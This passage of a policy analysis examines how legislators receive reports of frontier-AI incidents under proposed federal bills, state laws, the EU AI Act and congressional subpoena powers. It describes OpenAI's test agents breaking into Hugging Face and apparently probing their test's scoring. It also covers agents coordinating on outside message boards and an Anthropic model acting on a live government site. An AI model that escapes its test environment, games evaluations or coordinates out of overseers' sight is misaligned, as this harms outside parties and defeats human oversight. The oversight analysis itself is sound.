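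This is probably a drafting error. The bill's list of reportable activity is also in a paragraph (2), in subsection (b), and the drafters may have meant every report about something on that list. A department could choose to send the committees everything, but the text would support sending less, and the committees would have trouble objecting to the omission of reports they did not know about. Replacing "paragraph (2)" with "subsection (b) or paragraph (2)" would fix the error.

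Commerce would inform ten people:

- in the House, the Speaker, the minority leader, and the chairs of the Science, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence committees;
- in the Senate, the majority leader, the minority leader, and the chairs of the Commerce, Energy and Natural Resources, and Intelligence committees.

The list includes the six committee chairs but not their ranking members, the senior minority members of those committees. From January, eight of the ten recipients would be Democrats and two would be Republicans. The eight leaders named in the intelligence law split four to four between the parties when the same two parties lead both chambers. A Republican sponsor drafted this list while his party held the eight seats, so he now has a practical reason to add the six ranking members.

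The two Homeland Security committees are missing as well, although they oversee the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. The Senate committee has already shown interest in AI incidents. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs one of its subcommittees, began investigating OpenAI in September 2026.

The bill requires more detail in developers' reports to Commerce than in Commerce's notices to Congress. A developer's report would have to describe the incident, when the company discovered it, any safeguard that failed, and the known or suspected implications for national security or public safety. Commerce would then only have to "inform" the ten recipients "of each such report". It would not have to send a copy, put anything in writing or answer follow-up questions, so a phone call to a chair's office might be enough.

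The bill also leaves unclear whether a chair could share the notice with staff. Commerce would write procedures to protect sensitive information from unauthorized disclosure, and strict procedures could keep a chair from consulting staff, as happened to Rockefeller. Adding a sentence that lets each recipient consult staff with the right clearance would prevent this.

No federal, state or local government could use the information in a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting rules. The developer could still be liable for the underlying incident if someone established the facts independently.

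Congress made a similar bargain with companies in its 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but that law restricts only information that the government obtained solely through the reports. Moran's bill does not include the word "solely", so a regulator that learned the same facts elsewhere would have a weaker case for using them than under the 2022 law.

The restriction would not stop a committee from holding a hearing or Congress from passing a new law, since one statute cannot prevent a later one. But if several reports described the same flaw and a committee pressed Commerce to write a safety rule about it, the department's lawyers could object that the rule would use the reports to regulate the companies that filed them. A narrower restriction could protect a company from punishment based on its own report while letting an agency write rules for the whole industry.

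### What the FRONTIER Act owes to Congress

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the new under secretary at the Department of Commerce. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The bill would not require anyone to notify Congress of an individual incident, however serious.

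The yearly incident report to Congress, starting by 1 January 2028, would contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information. The under secretary would leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets, cybersecurity or methods of preventing risk. By contrast, section 3091 of the intelligence law bars an agency from withholding information from the intelligence committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure.

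State attorneys general could receive more information than members of Congress. An attorney general who opted in could receive the incident reports themselves and the assessments that independent verification organizations write about very large developers. If the bill's sponsors trust 50 state law offices with this material, they cannot easily argue that sharing it with two congressional committees is too great a security risk. The difference may be an oversight, or it may exist because attorneys general could enforce the law and committees could not.

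The bill would give Congress more information when the government restricts a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This means, roughly, a present or impending danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Within three days of issuing or renewing such an order, the Secretary would have to send it to Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the two Judiciary committees, along with the reasons for the order and any technical assessment behind it.

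The Secretary would also have seven days to notify the same committees, with reasons, whenever an order lapsed or was lifted or blocked. Each submission would have to be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. A twice-yearly report would cover all orders, hearings and lawsuits.

This is the best-drafted notice requirement in either bill. It has a clear trigger and a short deadline, and it gives the committees the documents themselves. Because the notice goes to the committees rather than to their chairs, a chair would have a harder time keeping it from the minority. It would matter most for provisional orders, which can last 45 days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. For several weeks, the four committees might therefore be the only ones outside the company and the executive branch who knew that the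 government had stopped a model.

The duty covers only decisions to act, however. If a verification organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary could then decline to issue an order, and no clause would require notice of the referral or the refusal, or their inclusion in the twice-yearly report. A committee would want to know about a refusal at least as much as about an order, since a developer can challenge an order in court but nobody has a similar reason to challenge inaction. A duty to report each referral within three days, along with the Secretary's decision, would close the gap.

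The sponsors have given Congress's own role little attention in public. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions Congress as a recipient only in connection with emergency orders and the audit agency's report on verification organizations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July version would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, whereas Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Until the revised text appears, the July version is the only one with wording a committee could rely on.

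### The Hugging Face attack on the bill's clock

These deadlines can be tested against the attack that prompted Hawley's investigation. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It told the public the next day.

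If Moran's bill had been in force, with OpenAI and the models involved already designated, OpenAI would have had until 27 July to report to Commerce, assuming it first had reason to believe on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If Commerce judged the risk imminent or ongoing, it would have had until 29 July to inform the ten recipients. By then, OpenAI's public statement would have been eight days old and Hugging Face's 13 days old.

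These are outer limits, and both OpenAI and Commerce could have moved faster. But the case depends heavily on when the notification period began. MeriTalk (2026) reports that an outside assessment published on 26 August found that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. The assessors did not determine when OpenAI learned of this. Hawley has accused the company of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue.

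The table gives the latest dates for four possible starting points. 31 May is an assumption, based on the last day of the month in which the agents started using the boards.

| OpenAI's clock starts | Report due at Commerce | Notice to Congress, risk imminent or ongoing | Notice to Congress, other risks, if the 30-day clause covers first reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May: OpenAI knows of the message boards | 7 June | 9 June | 7 July |
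| 13 July: OpenAI detects the attack as it ends | 20 July | 22 July | 19 August |
| 16 July: OpenAI suspects its agents after Hugging Face's disclosure | 23 July | 25 July | 22 August |
| 20 July: OpenAI traces the attack | 27 July | 29 July | 26 August |

Only the first row would have given Congress a warning before the attack. Commerce would probably not have treated a message board inside a test as an imminent risk of serious harm, so the 48-hour duty would not have applied, leaving only the 30-day clause. If that clause covered first reports, Congress would have heard by 7 July, four days before the attack began. If it covered only supplemental reports, Commerce would not have had to pass on the warning unless OpenAI sent an update. For an early warning like this one, the drafting slip matters more than whether the shorter deadline is 48 hours or, say, 24.

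A week's delay could also change how Commerce classified the attack. MeriTalk notes that the attackers' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued beyond 13 July. OpenAI might well therefore have had an ongoing risk to report when it identified its agents on 20 July. If it had contained them and reported on the last permitted day, Commerce could reasonably have concluded that the danger was over. The 48-hour duty would then not have applied, only because a week had passed. Commerce's rule on faster reporting would need a deadline of a day or two to prevent this.

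Even a notice on 29 July could have been useful if it contained more than the public statement. OpenAI would have had to tell Commerce when it had discovered the relevant information, and Hawley was still asking a similar question on 9 September. A committee with a copy of the report could have compared the company's answer with the later evidence, but the bill would not have given the ten recipients a right to a copy.

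OpenAI could argue that it owed no report under the clause about models that evade control. The clause excludes behavior in tests if the behavior arose solely through an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI stated that the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and the evaluation involved a model it had not released.

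The argument is weak, though a company's lawyers would probably make it. The evaluation prompted models to attack systems, but it wasn't designed to have them break into a real company. The assessors thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked. The "solely" requirement is therefore hard to satisfy. It is much less clear whether the behavior indicates how the model would act in deployment, and the developer would be the first to answer that question.

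The exclusion does not cover the clause about dangerous cyber capabilities, so OpenAI would probably have owed a report under that clause anyway. But a capability does not occur on a particular day, and OpenAI may have recognized its models' hacking ability well before July, in which case a report would have been due before the attack. The break-in would then have been new information for a supplemental report, which has no fixed deadline. Commerce would have had 30 days after receiving that report to inform Congress, so if OpenAI had sent it on 26 August, Congress might not have heard until 25 September.

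The FRONTIER Act would have led to a faster report but no notice to Congress. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, with no exception for tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report to the under secretary by 23 July. Congress would have received only an anonymized entry in a yearly summary.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran introduced a third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face would apparently meet neither condition, since it involved an unreleased model and began in a test.

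Developers need some exclusion for tests. They deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm Commerce with reports and might discourage the testing. But the reason for the exclusion no longer applies once a model reaches a system outside the test that belongs to someone else. If the exclusion ended at that point, ordinary experiments would remain exempt, and the duty would still cover both the attack on Hugging Face and the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a live government website.

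## Periodic reports on how a law is carried out

The duty legislatures most often impose on an agency is a yearly report. Congress does not yet get such a report on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws that require one. These laws make it possible to trace information from the company that discovers it to the legislators who are supposed to learn from it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, predates the FRONTIER Act and covers developers above the same computing threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. Legislators will write much of the later policy, so the success of this approach depends partly on how much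 of the evidence they see.

### What companies send to the state

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A company could probably comply in a paragraph. It may amend the report when it learns more but isn't required to.

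Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also tell the office about risks from models they use internally. Every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they choose, they send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk but keep the assessment itself.

New York and Illinois copied much of this text and tightened parts of it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-risk summaries needs the state's agreement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

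The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315, also sets a 72-hour deadline. From 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the act, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but sends the state a redacted copy. The act entitles state officials only to a redacted version, even if they ask for the report.

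### What the state sends to legislators

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Company's usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Can officials forward a single incident report to legislators? | Yes, if they choose | Probably, under a power to share with "other governmental entities" | Yes, if they choose |
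| First yearly report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Who receives the yearly report | The governor and the Legislature | The governor, four legislative leaders, and the chairs and ranking members of two committees | The governor and the General Assembly |

Only New York names specific committees. The report goes to the chair and ranking member of both the Senate Committee on Internet and Technology and the Assembly Committee on Science and Technology, and to the majority and minority leaders of both chambers. Including both parties avoids the partisan imbalance in the federal AI Incident Reporting Act's list of recipients. In California and Illinois the report goes to the legislature as a whole, so no particular chair is responsible for reading it or explaining a failure to follow up.

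In all three states, the yearly report contains only "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents, a phrase the FRONTIER Act also uses. So few companies work at the frontier that a report giving the month, the type of model and the kind of failure might identify the developer to anyone who follows the news. A conscientious official may therefore remove the details a legislator would need to judge whether incidents were serious or whether one company was responsible for most of them.

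The agencies must also leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to tell the Legislature that it left anything out. None of the three laws provides for a confidential annex to the yearly report, although the FRONTIER Act would allow a classified one when the government restricts a model.

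Legislators could get around these limits if officials forwarded the original incident reports. Under California's statute, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services "may" send the reports to the Legislature after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the Legislature has no right to ask for them. CalMatters (2025) overstated this provision when it reported that California would share the reports with legislators and the governor instead of the public.

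The internal-risk summaries have even less chance of reaching California's legislators. SB 53's forwarding clause covers incident and employee reports but not these summaries, and the yearly report covers only incidents. The office must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Yet several of the 2026 incidents involved models that companies were still testing, and a summary about internal use is a likely place for a warning about such a model. New York lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies. Illinois's forwarding clause doesn't mention them, but yearly reports in both New York and Illinois can include anything officials consider relevant to frontier model safety.

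California legislators will receive two other reports that may be more informative. The attorney general must summarize, again without names, the warnings submitted by employees responsible for managing critical risks. These employees can warn of a substantial danger before it causes harm, so the summary could cover problems that never became incidents. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Its report could be useful because it gives the Legislature a specific decision to make.

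A federal reporting law could reduce the information in the state reports. California, Illinois and New York all let a company follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's once officials have designated it. New York would still require the company to send the state's office a copy of each federal report when filing it. California and Illinois have no such requirement, so their legislators might learn less if those states accepted a federal law as equivalent.

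### California's first report

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so its first yearly report should cover the year in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it may not mention the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

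His reading follows from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, defined much as in the FRONTIER Act. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring or controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. For the fourth kind to apply, OpenAI would have had to conclude that its agents had deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe had risen, even if its test was arguably designed to elicit hacking and not deception of OpenAI.

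The office could therefore accurately report that no critical safety incidents occurred in 2026. A legislator who read only that report would badly misunderstand what happened that year. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's broader earlier bill, instead of vetoing it.

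OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants it to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would address the right kind of incident, but unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, companies could detect more of these incidents without having to report them, and the yearly total would stay the same.

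Legislators learned of the gap by questioning an official 20 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The yearly report was still almost five months away, and it might not have revealed the problem, because it would show a total of zero whether nothing had happened or the definition was too narrow. To distinguish between these cases, legislators would need the report to include how many events officials rejected after companies or members of the public submitted them, and why.

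### Reports that evaluate the law itself

Some mandates require a judgment on whether the law is working, which gives legislators more to act on than a count of incidents. The clearest federal example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. As introduced, it would set up a Department of Energy testing program for advanced AI and bar developers from deploying a model unless they complied with the program. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, drawing on the test results, and update it every year.

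The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This expiry date could improve the report more than any rule about its contents, because members would have to decide whether to keep the program, and officials who wanted it to continue would have a reason to make their case. The yearly authorization bill gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy similar leverage over the commission it oversaw. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the House bills lapse on 3 January 2027.

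Article 112 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and to send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the act as a whole and propose any amendments needed.

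The Article 112 reports cover whether the safety agency can do its job, which the state reports largely omit. California legislators will learn how many incidents the Office of Emergency Services reviewed, but they will learn how many qualified people reviewed them only if the office chooses to report it. Article 112 has a weakness too, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Commission will be evaluating its own department, and Parliament will need other evidence to check the result. The article also does not name a parliamentary committee to receive the reports, and four years is a long interval in this field.

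### Whether the reports arrive

Under SB 53, a company that fails to file a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law sets no penalty for an agency that sends its own report late. The Department of Technology must deliver its recommendations "on or before" 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a report every year "beginning" on that date, so it could argue that a first report delivered in autumn 2027 complied with the law.

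Federal agencies have missed much firmer deadlines. A nonproliferation law requires the State Department to report to Congress every six months on foreign transfers of weapons-related technology to Iran, North Korea and Syria. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the department had fallen far behind. The department did not deliver its report on 2011 transfers until December 2014, nearly three years after the period ended. The delay mattered because the reports can lead to sanctions on the people they identify.

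The best-known evidence about AI comes from *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University. They checked whether federal agencies had carried out two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. From public information, they could verify that agencies had implemented fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements. Nearly half of the agencies had not published a required inventory of their own uses of AI, including some that were demonstrably using AI.

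These figures cover only what the public could confirm, so they may understate what agencies did. Many of the requirements called for plans or guidance rather than reports to Congress. Still, many agencies had failed to publish a list of their own software, which is much easier than judging the risks of someone else's frontier model.

The record has improved since then. In December 2022 Congress wrote the inventory requirement into a statute. A year later the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, though 15 of the 20 inventories had missing or inaccurate entries. By the end of 2024 a combined inventory listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. It is hard to separate the statute's effect from the effects of the auditors' attention and the embarrassment the Stanford study caused, but agencies did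 more once outsiders were checking. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same audit office would review verification organizations every year, which would provide some of that checking. The three state laws do not assign an auditor to the agencies that write the required reports.

It is hard to establish whether anyone reads the reports. The House clerk's list of reports due to Congress has thousands of entries, far more than members and their staff can study. Congress has doubted their value, and a 1995 law ended many recurring reports unless Congress acted to keep them. In December 2022, Congress required the Government Publishing Office to put mandated reports on a public website, with exceptions for sensitive material. Outsiders can now more easily find a report that a committee has ignored and notice when one is missing.

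### Making a yearly report worth having

The main argument for yearly reports is that they create a record even when there is no scandal. A new committee chair can see what officials told the previous chair and compare one year with the next. The report also gives the committee a regular occasion to question the agency's head, including in years when AI is out of the news. New York's version adds recommended changes to the law, so a hearing could begin with a proposal. The exemptions from public-records law cover the individual incident reports but not the yearly summaries, so journalists and researchers should be able to read the summaries too.

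Yearly reports can reach legislators long after an incident. If a developer discovered an incident on 4 January 2027, it would have to notify New York's office by 7 January and California's by 19 January. Unless officials forwarded the report, legislators in either state might not learn of the incident until 2028, and then only as part of a total. Illinois legislators might wait until January 2029, by which time the developer could have replaced the model involved several times.

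Reports can also become less informative as they become routine. An agency that has to produce one every January will tend to reuse last year's text, especially if the committee has never objected. Legislators may even be worse off if they treat the report's arrival as proof that someone is watching the industry. The Hugging Face hearing is a reason for some optimism because the California committee didn't wait for the report, but it was responding to an attack that was already public.

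A few changes would make the yearly report more useful with little added burden on companies. A statute could require a named committee to hold a hearing within, say, 60 days of receiving the report, although a legislature can usually waive such a rule for itself. The statute could also require the agency to list the kinds of information it withheld and to state how many incident reports it had received, rejected and forwarded. The most useful change would be to give the chair and ranking member a right to read, in confidence, the original reports behind the totals. SB 53 already allows California officials to share those documents with the Legislature, so the only difference would be that officials could no longer refuse.

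## Getting records and testimony from AI companies

A legislator with access to every incident report still sees only what the company chose to write. To find out what the company left out, a committee needs the underlying logs and emails, or an employee who will answer questions about them. Congress can compel a private company to supply both, but a company that resists can delay the process by more than a year.

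### From a letter to a court order

A committee usually starts with a letter asking the company to respond voluntarily. Lying in the response can be a crime if the letter is part of an investigation that a committee has authorized under its rules. The federal false-statements law probably doesn't cover replies to members who write on their own, so misleading the minority party carries less legal risk than misleading a chair.

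If the letter fails, the committee can issue a subpoena. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress can compel a private citizen to give evidence on a subject on which it could legislate. Congress can plainly legislate on AI safety, so a developer would struggle to show that questions about an escaped model had no legislative purpose. It would do better to argue that a particular demand was irrelevant to the inquiry or unreasonably broad. The Fifth Amendment also lets an executive refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but corporations do not have this privilege.

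Committees and companies settle most disputes by bargaining at this point. If the company still refuses, the committee can recommend that the full chamber hold the witness in contempt, a misdemeanor that carries one to twelve months in jail. If the chamber agrees, it sends the case to the US attorney in Washington. The statute requires the US attorney to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department maintains that it may decline.

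In September 2024 the Senate voted unanimously to hold Ralph de la Torre, the head of the hospital chain Steward Health Care, in criminal contempt for skipping a hearing despite a subpoena. It was the Senate's first such vote since 1971. A contempt prosecution punishes the refusal to comply but does not itself produce any documents. Democrats who seek a prosecution in 2027 would also depend on the Justice Department to bring it, under a president who opposes slowing AI development.

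A committee that wants the records more than the punishment needs a court order, because a judge can keep fining or jailing someone who disobeys. The Senate has a statute for this purpose and the House does not. When the House sued to make the former White House counsel Don McGahn testify, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in August 2020 that it had no right to bring the suit. The court later vacated that ruling, which left the question open. A House committee that sued an AI developer might have to litigate its right to sue before anyone discussed the documents. (Each chamber can also arrest a witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.)

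### The Backpage case

Under 28 U.S.C. 1365, enacted in 1978, the Senate or an authorized committee can ask the federal district court in Washington to enforce a subpoena. The statute excludes most cases against federal officials, so it mainly applies to private people. It covers "any natural person" and entities acting "under color or authority of State law", so it is unclear whether it covers an ordinary company. A committee can avoid this question by addressing its subpoena to the company's chief executive, as the Senate did with Backpage, a classified advertising website.

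The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was examining sex trafficking through the site and wanted to know how Backpage screened its advertisements.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July 2015 | The subcommittee subpoenas Backpage |
| 1 October 2015 | It withdraws that subpoena and sends a narrower one to Carl Ferrer, the chief executive |
| 19 November 2015 | Ferrer fails to appear at a hearing |
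| 17 March 2016 | The Senate votes 96 to 0 to authorize a lawsuit |
| 29 March 2016 | The subcommittee files the suit |
| 5 August 2016 | A district judge orders Ferrer to comply within ten days |
| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court refuses to put the order on hold |
| 10 January 2017 | The subcommittee holds a hearing on its findings; Ferrer invokes the Fifth Amendment |
| 16 May 2017 | The appeals court dismisses Ferrer's appeal as moot, since the investigation is over, and vacates the order |

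The Senate took 14 months to get from the first subpoena to the Supreme Court's refusal, even though it won every contested ruling on enforcement. At that pace, a committee that subpoenaed a developer on 3 January 2027 would get the disputed records in about March 2028.

Backpage did eventually hand over more than a million pages of documents. From these, the subcommittee learned that the company's software had removed words suggesting that a child was for sale, and that the company had still published the advertisements. Backpage is unlikely to have disclosed this in reply to a letter asking for information.

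The Senate caused some of the delay by rewriting its subpoena after three months and by waiting four months after the missed hearing to vote to sue. An AI developer might give in sooner than Backpage did, because it wants government contracts and wants to keep its say in pending legislation. But a developer with billions of dollars in revenue can afford to litigate for as long as the courts allow, and the vacated order leaves it free to raise Ferrer's arguments again.

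### Trade secrets

Ferrer relied mainly on the First Amendment. A developer would be more likely to object that the committee was asking for trade secrets, and sometimes that objection would be accurate. Hawley's letter to OpenAI, for example, asked for source code.

A trade-secret objection does not by itself defeat a subpoena. Trade-secret law protects owners against theft and misuse, but it gives them no general right to withhold evidence from someone with legal authority to demand it. Courts routinely order companies to produce trade secrets under conditions that limit who can see them. No statute exempts trade secrets from congressional subpoenas. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public, but expressly does not authorize withholding them from Congress.

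In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a House subcommittee wanted Ashland's estimates of its natural gas reserves, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held. Ashland claimed the estimates were trade secrets and sued to stop the agency from handing them over. The appeals court in Washington refused to block the transfer, reasoning that judges should presume congressional committees will handle such information responsibly.

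That presumption will not reassure every company. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, so a developer could not recover damages from a senator who read its secrets aloud at a hearing. Model weights are a greater risk because anyone who copied them could run the model, and a committee has no good reason to store them on its own computers.

These concerns justify limits on how a committee sees the material. Its staff could read source code on the company's premises, for example, and the company could remove working hacking instructions from the logs it supplies. A developer that refused even these terms would struggle to convince a judge that it was refusing in order to protect secrets.

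A committee might also get some of the records from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rather than from the company. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from both developers in October 2026. The commission's governing law lets it share confidential business material with congressional committees if it notifies the company. This would help only if the FTC had asked for the documents the committee needs.

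### Two statutes that promise committees information

Federal law gives some named committees a right to records that the executive branch holds, and two of these rights have led to long lawsuits. Such rights are the closest precedents for a law that would let a committee obtain a developer's incident reports from the Commerce Department.

The tax-return law, 26 U.S.C. 6103(f), is clear that the Treasury "shall furnish" any tax return the chair of the House Ways and Means Committee requests in writing. The committee must be in closed session to receive anything that identifies a taxpayer, unless the taxpayer agrees otherwise. On 3 April 2019 the chairman, Richard Neal, requested six years of President Trump's returns. The Treasury refused in May, saying the request lacked a legitimate legislative purpose, and the committee sued in July.

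In January 2020 the judge paused the case to await a ruling in the McGahn dispute. The Justice Department changed its position in July 2021, after President Biden took office, and advised the Treasury to comply. Trump, by then a private citizen, kept fighting the request in court but lost before the district judge that December and the appeals court in August 2022. The Supreme Court turned him down on 22 November 2022, and the Treasury delivered the returns about a week later, more than three and a half years after Neal's letter. Neal's committee had about five weeks to use them before Republicans took control of the House on 3 January 2023.

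The delay arose because the department that held the records first refused to hand them over, and then the person they concerned sued to block their release. Requests under an AI statute could be delayed in both ways. If a committee asked Commerce for OpenAI's incident reports, the department might side with the company, and if it didn't, the company could sue.

A president's tax returns are an extreme case. The courts had to weigh the separation of powers, which would matter much less in a dispute over a company's test logs. But the statute gave the committee a clear right without a deadline or an enforcement procedure, which made it easy to refuse.

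The seven-member rule, 5 U.S.C. 2954, dates from 1928. It requires an agency to answer requests from any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five members of the corresponding Senate committee, on subjects within the committee's jurisdiction.

In early 2017, Democrats on the House committee used the rule to ask the General Services Administration about its lease of a Washington building to Trump's hotel company. The agency withheld much of what they asked for, and they sued that November in the case that became *Maloney v. Murphy*. A district judge dismissed the suit in 2018, holding that individual members lacked standing. The appeals court reversed that decision in December 2020. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal in May 2023, but the members then dropped their case, and in June the justices vacated the appeals court's ruling.

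After six years, it was still unclear whether a court would enforce the rule. From January, seven Republicans on the House committee could use it to request CAISI's test results or Commerce's file on an AI incident. Their own party's administration might comply, but if it did not, they would have to argue standing from the beginning.

### What Congress asked of OpenAI

Members of Congress sent OpenAI at least six letters between August and October 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led the first House request, in which he and 28 colleagues sent the company 23 questions on 10 August and gave it two weeks to answer. These members belonged to the minority, so they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). House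 Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify under oath.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. According to Mother Jones, it provided only some of the internal logs that the members wanted. But Casar told the company in a letter on 2 September, "You have failed to release the logs like the letter asked," as quoted in the Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

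Anthropic, which had received a similar letter, also disappointed Casar. It did not say how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside the closed environment it was allowed to work in. Legislators need that number to judge whether such incidents are rare, and only the company could provide it. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September for both companies.

In a follow-up letter of 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained that in August OpenAI had also left out a warning from two employees (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Months before the attack, the employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The members had learned this from the *New York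 Times*. A company can read each question in a letter narrowly, and members without access to its emails can't tell when it has done so.

The October letter also concerned three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. It reportedly did so after finding disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers denied sharing anything confidential outside the company. Whoever is right, the firings may discourage other employees from contacting members of Congress. A subpoena would give them some protection, because a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering one. The members asked OpenAI to respond by 13 November.

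The Senate requests came in September. Hawley could ask with more authority than Casar because he chaired a subcommittee. In a letter of 9 September, he asked OpenAI 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. According to MeriTalk, his requests included a complete timeline of the incident, logs, internal communications and the agreements governing the work of the company's outside auditors. He also asked about a second wave of attacks that he said had targeted OpenAI's own systems. According to Mother Jones, one question covered every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

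Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on the same day, asking for records about reports that its agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another. He was also troubled by reports that the company had restricted the outside audit (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). Journalists had again learned more than Congress. Reuters found that the agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other sites (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*).

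Senator Chris Van Hollen instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models. His letter may have been the most practical, since those agencies employ people who could use the information, though Congress would then have had to get the results from the agencies. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a company spokesman answered the senators by pointing to OpenAI's investigation and the detailed report it had already published.

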